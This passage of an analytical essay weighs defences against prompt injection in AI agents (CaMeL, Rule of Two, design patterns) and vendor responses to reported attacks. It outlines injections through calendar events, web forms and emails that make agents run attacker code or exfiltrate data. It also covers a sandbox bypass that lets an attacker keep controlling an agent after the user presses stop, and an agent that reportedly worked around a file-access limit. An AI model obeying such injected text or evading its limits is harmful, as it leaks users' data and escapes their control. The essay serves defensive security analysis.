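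Hardy wanted a program to indicate the authority behind each operation, and CaMeL comes close to this. Its program fixes each operation, on Anna's authority, before the stranger's text arrives, and labels mark whatever he contributes afterwards. CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", but its capabilities are labels that restrict what a program may do with a value, whereas Hardy's grant access to a resource. Semgrep proposes capabilities closer to Hardy's. An agent asked to summarize quarterly reports would request a capability to read the reports folder for five minutes. If a report contained a hidden instruction to delete files, the deletion would fail. This would help assistant B, but C would still hold capabilities for both reading and replying.

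### What CaMeL costs

A low attack rate is only impressive if the agent also finishes its work, since an agent that does nothing is safe. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports a very low attack rate for CaMeL with the model MiniMax-M2.7, but much of that protection came in runs where the agent didn't finish the user's task, often because it stopped too early.

CaMeL lowers task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five models in teams of agents, where one agent delegates work to others. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, whereas an ordinary agent can add a step if it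 discovers halfway through that it needs one.

On a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of that reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded against Fable 5 in 1.5% of cases and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large public competition.

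These figures cover only the loss from the fixed plan, because Peters-Gill and colleagues set no security policies for the final check. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL completes half as many AgentDojo banking tasks when its policy checks are on. They also built an agent that always enforces its label checks, on a foundation with machine-checked proofs. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Some of the drop in completed tasks may therefore come from how CaMeL applies its checks rather than from tracking sources as such.

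CaMeL's labels also have gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that sets a variable to "false" unless a customer's balance exceeds some amount. When it does, the program skips the assignment, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret, even though its value reveals something about the balance. Rajani and colleagues' example with 41 and 42 shows the same kind of gap.

Labels can also be lost when one agent passes a request to another. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' demonstration, one agent summarized job applicants' details from a database and asked a second agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hostile instruction, which became part of that request. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the details to an outsider, even though both agents followed CaMeL's rules. Sending instructions and data between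 agents through separate channels stopped all the remaining attacks, but reduced the share of tasks completed by about a further three percentage points.

### Simpler restrictions

Developers can get part of this protection without tracking every value. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The designs follow this principle to different degrees.

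| Design | How it works | What hostile text in the data can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, since the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the tool calls before reading any data | Change inputs, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
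| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the data, and the one with tools handles the results unseen | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change the content of messages, unless labels prevent it |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request from the prompt before the model answers | It depends on the design, which mainly targets hostile users |

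Splitting C's work into twelve separate replies is close to map-reduce, except that a free-text reply is much less restricted than a yes-or-no answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to be able to offer reliable guarantees. Their designs work by giving up the ability to do arbitrary tasks, which is easier to accept in a customer service bot than in an assistant that people buy for its flexibility.

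Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler for developers to check. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't run unattended and needs human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

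Assistant A passes with a read-only token. Assistant B passes while summarizing if the application withholds the sending tool. If Anna then asks it to send a reply, it should start a new session first, because otherwise the stranger's email will still be in the prompt. Assistant C has all three properties and fails if it sends mail while Anna is on a plane and can't check it. Meta suggests that a similar mail assistant either read only messages from trusted senders, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

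The rule doesn't test for excess permissions. C has only the permissions it needs and still fails, while an agent that never reads anything from strangers can pass with far more access than its job requires. Meta lists excessive privileges among the dangers the rule doesn't address, and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

Meta's support assistant, which handed over Instagram accounts in 2026, had all three properties. It took requests from people it couldn't identify, had access to accounts and could reset their passwords. The rule would still have allowed it to run without human approval because comparing email addresses was supposed to validate the requests, but a bug in that comparison removed the protection.

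### False information and borrowed instructions

None of these designs stops a stranger from lying. If his email claims that Anna's hearing has moved to Friday, the quarantined model will output that claim, and the plan will put it in her summary. If she asks an agent to pay the invoices in her inbox, he can send a false invoice that contains no hidden instructions. CaMeL's labels help with the invoice, since the interpreter can block payment to an account number that came from an untrusted email. They do little to keep false claims out of the summary, which is supposed to contain what other people wrote.

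False information can also influence an agent's choices. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that trick an agent into preferring one legitimate hotel or product over another, because the user asked the agent to book a hotel. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a related problem for agents that operate a computer's screen, in which attackers imitate a cookie banner. A defence that compared the answers of several models struggled to tell false banners from real ones without interfering with ordinary tasks.

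Some requests require the agent to take instructions from someone other than the user. When a user asks an agent to do what Alice's email says, a plan made before anyone reads the email can't contain the right steps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about programming agents that have to follow outside documentation, and suggests that the agent could have more freedom if the publisher had validly signed the documentation. A signature on Alice's email would confirm that she wrote it, but the user would still have to decide how much she may ask for. Progent asks the user to approve such requests as an expansion of the agent's permissions, and Garby and colleagues require the programmer to mark each place where untrusted data becomes trusted.

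Requests that don't determine the agent's steps in advance may be more common in practice than in benchmarks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on tasks that change as they proceed. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed about half of these tasks under attack, as it did on AgentDojo. With any of the GPT-4o-based defences in the comparison, it completed far fewer of the AgentDyn tasks. Results from AgentDojo, where the request usually determines the steps, may therefore overstate how well systems that plan in advance work.

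### When a missing safeguard becomes a defect

These designs let a researcher describe a missing safeguard precisely. For assistant B, the researcher could report that the sending tool remains available while the assistant carries out a request for a summary. The developer could fix that by choosing the tools before the model reads any mail, and the researcher could test the fix by planting the same email and checking that the application refuses the call. For assistant C, the researcher could report that the application sends one correspondent text derived from another's mail without checking whether the recipient may read it. CWE-1426 could cover that missing check, and nobody would have to call C's permissions excessive.

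Whether a missing check of this kind is a vulnerability depends partly on how common the check is, as the CVE rule on denial-of-service defences suggests. Shi and colleagues supply an add-on for LangChain that takes a few lines of code, so developers can less easily argue that a per-task policy would mean rebuilding the product. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies that a valid credential doesn't by itself establish which actions are authorised, and that they must verify on whose behalf an agent acts. However, this is advice to customers and doesn't show how many products include such checks.

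The case for reporting a flaw in assistant B is already fairly good. Withholding a sending tool during a summary is easy, and the user loses little if the application gets it wrong, because she can ask again. For assistant C, a developer can argue that leaving out a defence like CaMeL is reasonable because it prevents agents from completing a substantial share of the tasks that users want done. That argument will weaken if better models continue to reduce that share. The Rule of Two is easier to cite against C today, because a researcher can establish that an unattended agent has all three properties without settling what it needs. But the rule is only Meta's guideline, and Meta expects that some popular uses won't fit it.

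## Why vendors rarely accept excess permission as the flaw

When researchers reported attacks on agents in 2025 and 2026, vendors often answered that the customer had chosen the agent's permissions, or that the attack had crossed no security boundary. In several cases they fixed something anyway, but usually the route by which data left or a check that had failed.

### What four vendors said

Anthropic came closest to refusing outright, in a dispute over Claude Desktop Extensions. These are tool servers that a user installs with one click to connect Claude to other services and to programs on her computer. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, a report by the browser security company LayerX, explains that the extensions run without a sandbox and with full privileges on the computer, so they can read any file, run commands and use stored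 credentials.

A LayerX tester asked Claude to check his latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event, titled "Task Management", contained instructions to download code from a repository and run it. Claude passed them to Desktop Commander, an extension that runs commands, and the code ran. Anyone who could add an event to the calendar could therefore take over the computer. LayerX rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10.

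LayerX said Anthropic had decided not to fix the problem "at this time", and Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reported the same. Anthropic confirmed much of LayerX's report, according to CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026). But its spokesperson, Jennifer Martinez, said the attack worked only on users who had deliberately installed these tools and let them run without prompts. She said the user's configuration and the computer's existing controls set the security boundary. She added that all language models are susceptible to prompt injection and that the industry is working on it.

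LayerX says the attack required no confirmation prompt, while Anthropic says the user had turned the prompts off. Both may be right, because in 2025 Claude Desktop asked before each tool call by default but let users choose "always allow", a setting LayerX doesn't mention.

Salesforce gave a similar answer about Agentforce, its product for building agents that work with customer records. In April 2026, the security company Capsule described an attack called PipeLeak, in which an attacker put instructions in a public contact form for prospective customers. When an employee asked the agent to review that entry, it collected other prospective customers' records and emailed them to an outsider. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), Capsule said Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the way the data left "configuration-specific",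 because customers could turn on human approval. Capsule replied that approving everything defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent, and that the defaults were insecure.

Salesforce then announced that it had fixed "the specific scenario described" and that agents' email actions now required human approval unless a customer turned that requirement off, according to Claw Times, which relayed a report by the technology site VentureBeat.

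Google's answers about Antigravity, its programming tool, were less consistent. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, published a week after the tool's release in November 2025, reports that the model decided by default which terminal commands were safe to run. Tools from connected servers ran with no approval step. Google had built Antigravity on code licensed from another product, Windsurf, and Rehberger had reported some of the same vulnerabilities to Windsurf that May. As reports about Antigravity came in, Google published a list of known issues. Willison notes that it included data leaks and code execution through prompt injection, which earned no reward although Google was working on fixes. He also quotes a researcher who said Google had classed his report as "intended behavior".

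Microsoft's position is clearest in its response to four Copilot issues reported by John Russell, a security engineer, though none concerned excess permissions. According to TecnetOne, these included revealing the developer's instructions, getting forbidden file types past the upload filter by encoding them as text, and running commands inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment. Microsoft replied that none of this crossed a security boundary, because the effects stayed within the user's own session and gave nobody unauthorised data or extra privileges. Russell objected that Claude refused the same inputs, so Microsoft couldn't blame a limitation of all language models.

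### "The user granted it"

Anthropic's defence follows a long-standing convention for desktop software. Someone who installs a program that can run commands accepts that it will do so. Martinez advised users to treat tool servers with the same caution as other third-party software. Under the CVE rules, a weakness is also less likely to count as a vulnerability when it results from an authorised user changing a well-documented default.

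The defence is weaker given what the user agreed to. She installed the calendar extension so that Claude could read her appointments, and Desktop Commander so that Claude could run commands for her. Neither decision covers running commands that someone else wrote in a calendar invitation. LayerX argues that calendar data should never reach a tool that runs code unless the user has given informed consent at least once. Clicking "always allow" for Desktop Commander doesn't give that consent, because the button names only that tool and the danger comes from combining it with the calendar extension.

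Consent also means less when the product is useless without it. Antigravity asks users whether they trust a project, and warns that the agent may take unsafe actions that leak or destroy data. Mindgard, a security company, points out that users must agree before they can use any core function, whereas users of the code editor VS Code can decline and still do most of their work. Mindgard describes Antigravity's dialog as "the entry point to the product rather than a deliberate conferral of privileges".

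Anthropic's position is stronger when the user deliberately turned off a working safeguard. If LayerX's tester did that, he accepted some risk from commands running unattended. But Anthropic designed the options, and it could have included one that skipped permission prompts for his own requests but kept them for anything that originated in outside text. That would require tracking where the text came from, which is the hard part of designs like CaMeL.

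### Whether anything crosses a boundary

A report that cited only assistant A's token would presumably fail both Microsoft's test and the CVE rules, because an unused permission harms nobody.

Microsoft's reward rules apply the same idea to prompt injection. On its AI bounty page, the company says injection attacks with no security impact on anyone but the attacker typically earn nothing. This seems reasonable for someone who tricks Copilot into showing him its instructions. The rule wouldn't exclude the attack on Anna, because that attack harms someone other than the person who wrote the email.

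Microsoft has accepted attacks of that kind. It assigned CVE numbers to EchoLeak and to ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520), in which text entered in a web form made a Copilot Studio agent email customer data to an attacker. Capsule, which found ShareLeak, called a CVE number for prompt injection in a platform for building agents "highly unusual", according to Claw Times. Reports about agents can therefore pass the boundary test if they demonstrate a whole attack, and a researcher who wants an excess permission recorded has to report it as part of one.

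The argument fails when a vendor also disclaims responsibility for the injection. In its statement on Desktop Extensions, Anthropic attributes the permissions to the user and the injection to a weakness shared by all language models. Each point is defensible by itself, but accepting both means the vendor has no flaw to fix, even though a stranger can take over a computer through a calendar event.

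A vendor that considers prompt injection unsolved can still control the default permissions, the sandbox and the checks on tool calls. The more firmly it says that nobody can prevent injection, the harder it is to dismiss a complaint about what a model is allowed to do after an injection.

### The task that the vendor can't see

Whether a permission is excessive depends on the agent's task, which companies that sell tools for building agents often don't know. A sales agent that follows up enquiries has to email strangers, while one that only ranks the enquiries doesn't. Salesforce could supply the same product for both.

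Vendors use this difference to divide responsibility between themselves and their customers. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* tells customers that they must design agents to access only the information their tasks require. The rules of Microsoft's reward programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which ran in February and March 2026, typically excluded vulnerabilities in "a user-created agent that has an insecure design" and those that result from a user's configuration. Under such rules, a customer who builds assistant A on the vendor's platform is responsible for the mistake.

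That is a fair answer to a report about one customer's agent, but not to one about defaults, which the vendor chooses before the customer has any task. Salesforce has shown that a vendor can rank actions by danger without knowing who will use them. In August 2025, its *Security Advisories* announced that eight agent actions, including cancelling an order, resetting a password and adding a comment to a customer's case, would require human confirmation. Salesforce called the change "proactive" and said it was meant to reduce the risk from prompt injection.

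The vendor's software also receives the request when the agent runs. In Capsule's attack, an employee asked for a review of one enquiry. The agent then exported other people's records in bulk, and Capsule found no cap on the volume. Salesforce couldn't have known in advance what the employee would ask for, but its product could have compared the export with her request, as systems like Progent do. Even a simple limit on how many records an agent may email at once would have reduced the damage.

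The argument is weakest for finished products whose tasks the vendor defined. The maker of a mail summarizer, for example, knows that summarizing mail doesn't require sending any.

### No single patch, and a less useful agent

Roy Ben Alta, who runs the AI company Oakie.ai and used to be a director of AI at Meta, defended Anthropic's decision in CSO Online's article. He said nobody can fix agents' ability to chain actions together, because "that's their purpose". Instead, he thought companies should control which extensions their staff install and monitor their use, although he also thought Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries.

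LayerX researcher Roy Paz agreed that the repair would be large and expected it to take weeks of work and a full redesign. Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, said the industry has no common standard for describing what an agent may do, so any one company could only restrict actions case by case.

Narrower access also makes some products worse. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* describes Copilot's broad access across Microsoft 365 as both its core value and the reason a successful attack does so much harm. If Copilot could read only the open document, it would leak less, but it couldn't answer questions about last month's emails.

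A restriction that blocks ordinary work can lead users to give an agent more access than a looser restriction would have. In *"Agent Non-Workspace File Access" needed for the agent to work*, a thread on Google's developer forum, an Antigravity user complained that a limit on file access had stopped the agent from reading the project's own files. The agent suggested turning the check off or adding the folders again. Adding them didn't help, so the user gave the agent access to everything on the computer, while calling that an unacceptable security risk. The user also said that the agent had once worked around the limit while it was still on. This is one person's account, and a bug may explain it.

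Critics of Anthropic reply that useful protections already existed. Rock Lambros, who heads the security firm RockCyber, pointed out that Anthropic had built a sandbox for Claude Code and then released Desktop Extensions without one. Paz said that when he tested Copilot, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, all of them asked before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. LayerX sells browser security, so it had a commercial reason to call the contrast "stark", but another vendor could easily check the claim.

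Asking the user before text from a calendar reaches a tool that runs code would take far less work than a redesign and would leave Claude's permissions unchanged. But it would protect only users who read the prompt, and few of Anthropic's own testers read carefully enough to catch a dangerous command. A sandbox would protect the others but prevent some of the work that people install Desktop Commander to do. These drawbacks explain why a vendor might choose a partial remedy, but not why it would choose none.

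### If every broad permission were a vulnerability

Ben Alta also said the problem wasn't unique to Anthropic, since any agent that reads outside data and can run commands on the local machine offers a similar path. This points to a practical objection to treating excess permission as the flaw. If having more permission than the task needs were enough alone to make an agent vulnerable, almost every agent with a fixed token would be vulnerable from the day it was installed, and no ordinary update would fix it. Security teams use CVE records to decide what to patch, and a record that applied to every product they owned wouldn't help them decide.

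A related dispute, though not about excess permissions, shows how many systems one such decision can affect. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the official software kits for the Model Context Protocol allow attackers to run commands on vulnerable systems. OX calls this an architectural decision rather than a traditional coding error. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. Accepting OX's view would have meant declaring a fault in software with more than 150 million downloads.

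Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research firm IDC, rejected the idea that such exposure is "simply a fact of life" with autonomous agents. He blamed a young software company for moving into a field whose implications it didn't understand. A common design can also be faulty, and the CVE rules allow for this.

Researchers can avoid most of the objection by reporting only standing excess, which would cover assistant A but not B or C. This addresses the concern that the category has no limit, but it leaves out a lot, including B, which leaked the same letters as A.

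### Cost and liability

Critics sometimes suspect that vendors avoid admitting a design flaw because the admission would be expensive. Paz's estimate of weeks of engineering work gives some support to the claim about expense, although he is a critic guessing at another company's schedule. LayerX writes that resistance "often emerges" when a fix would restrict a model's autonomy or require new boundaries between connectors, but this is a generalisation, and LayerX offers no evidence of what Anthropic's staff discussed.

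Fear of liability is another possible motive, but it too is inferred. Martinez's statement and Salesforce's guidance both assign responsibility to customers, which would help a company defending a lawsuit. Neither mentions lawsuits, though, and a company could assign responsibility to customers because it believes they are better placed to decide. Ben Alta, who doesn't work for Anthropic, made much the same argument as the company. Microsoft also gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, so embarrassment doesn't always stop a vendor from admitting a serious flaw in an agent. Embarrassment may still be a stronger deterrent when the flaw is a permission, because a vendor can say that a leak has been fixed, whereas admitting that an agent has too much access invites questions about every customer who still uses it.

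Reward money gives researchers a clearer incentive not to report excess permission as the flaw. Microsoft's programme for Copilot offered up to $20,000 for improper access control and up to $8,000 for information disclosure, but had no category for unnecessary privileges or for unauthorised actions by an agent. It also typically excluded problems that Microsoft could address by changing the documentation alone, so a report that ended in advice to choose narrower permissions would usually have earned nothing. A researcher with a working attack on assistant A would therefore do better to describe a missing check than an unneeded token. A category for unauthorised agent actions would reward attacks on assistants B and C as well, but it would still cover the agent's actions rather than its permissions.

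However, a vendor can accept that an issue is a flaw without offering a reward for it. Google, for example, paid nothing for Antigravity's known issues while it worked on fixing them.

### What the accepted reports changed

Vendors have accepted many reports about agents, and their repairs show which part of the attack they regarded as theirs.

| Case | What the vendor did | Part of the attack it addressed |
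|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak (Salesforce, 2025) | Stopped agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses | Route out |
| PipeLeak (Salesforce, 2026) | Required approval by default for agents' email actions | Autonomy |
| Antigravity's Secure Mode (Google, 2026) | Patched a flaw that let a tool call escape the mode's checks | Missing check |
| Copilot Cowork's sandbox (Microsoft, 2026) | Closed a way around the block on network access | Route out |
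| ReLeak (Microsoft, 2026) | Patched three ways for Copilot to leak data | Route out |

Google's repair to Antigravity was an ordinary bug fix. Secure Mode, a setting for cautious users, restricts what Antigravity may do. Pillar Security found a tool call that ran before those restrictions applied, so an attacker could run code even with the setting on. CyberScoop reports that Google patched the flaw within eight weeks and paid a bounty. Meta likewise promised to repair the faulty email comparison behind the Instagram takeovers, and a flaw that made GitHub's lockdown mode run queries with the wrong user's credentials got a CVE number. In each case the vendor had already decided what the check should do, so nobody had to argue about how much access an agent should have.

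The most recent case is ReLeak, the security company Cato's name for three methods that *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes as similar. The attacker sends an email that the target never has to open. When the target later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves the email and follows its instructions. The data leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Microsoft patched the three routes between September 17 and November 15, and that Cato knew of no real attacks. Copilot's access to work emails, chats and files determined how much could leak, but the three attacks differ in how the data leaves.

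Blocking one route by which data can leave is quick and easy to test, and users seldom miss that route, but an agent usually has others. Noma Security, which found ForcedLeak, blamed it partly on "overly permissive AI model behavior", according to The Hacker News (2025). Salesforce responded by restricting the web addresses that agents could send output to. Seven months later, Capsule's attack extracted the same kind of records by email, which that restriction didn't cover.

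Yet some of these repairs did remove an excess, whatever the vendor called it. An agent that reviews sales enquiries doesn't need to send data to arbitrary web addresses, so this ability was excessive by OWASP's definition, and Salesforce removed it. Salesforce's later change to email actions addressed excessive autonomy. These vendors didn't change the agents' access to data, which is harder to call excessive because Copilot and Agentforce need it to answer questions.

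Supabase's advice to connect in read-only mode went further than most of these repairs because it reduces what the agent may do, but Supabase left customers to make the change.

### How strong the evidence is

The claim that vendors rarely accept excess permission as the flaw is based on about a dozen publicised disputes and fixes, not on a count of accepted and refused reports. These cases are a skewed sample, because a researcher whose report is refused has good reason to publish, while a vendor that quietly drops an unneeded scope from its next version may never announce why. Vendors also accept unnecessary privileges as a weakness in other software, as in the records that cite CWE-250.

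Researchers also seldom report excess permission as the flaw. Russell's reports were about filters and hidden instructions. LayerX objected to the extensions' full privileges, but it identified the root cause as Claude's ability to move data from a low-risk connector to a high-risk one, which is closer to a missing check than to an excess permission.

PromptArmor, another security company, declined to call such a problem a bug. Its *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an agent that works with all of its user's Microsoft permissions. A user uploads a file of instructions found online that contains a few hostile lines. The agent then creates download links that work for anyone, hides them in image addresses, and sends the user a Teams message containing the images. When she opens the message, her computer requests the images and the attacker receives the links. The attack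 worked in all five trials.

PromptArmor attributed the risk to the design of a system where agents act with delegated authority across a whole company, "rather than to a specific bug". It told administrators that the main way to limit the damage was to cut excessive permissions. It could have made the narrower complaint that Copilot Cowork did not behave as documented. Microsoft's documentation said that the agent asks before sending an email or posting in Teams, but it did not ask when the recipient was the user herself, and she had no setting to change this.

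PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes a specific fault, a way around the sandbox's network block. It let an attacker send the agent commands and collect the results even after the user pressed stop. PromptArmor reported the fault on June 24, 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by August 19, but the agent still works with its user's full permissions.
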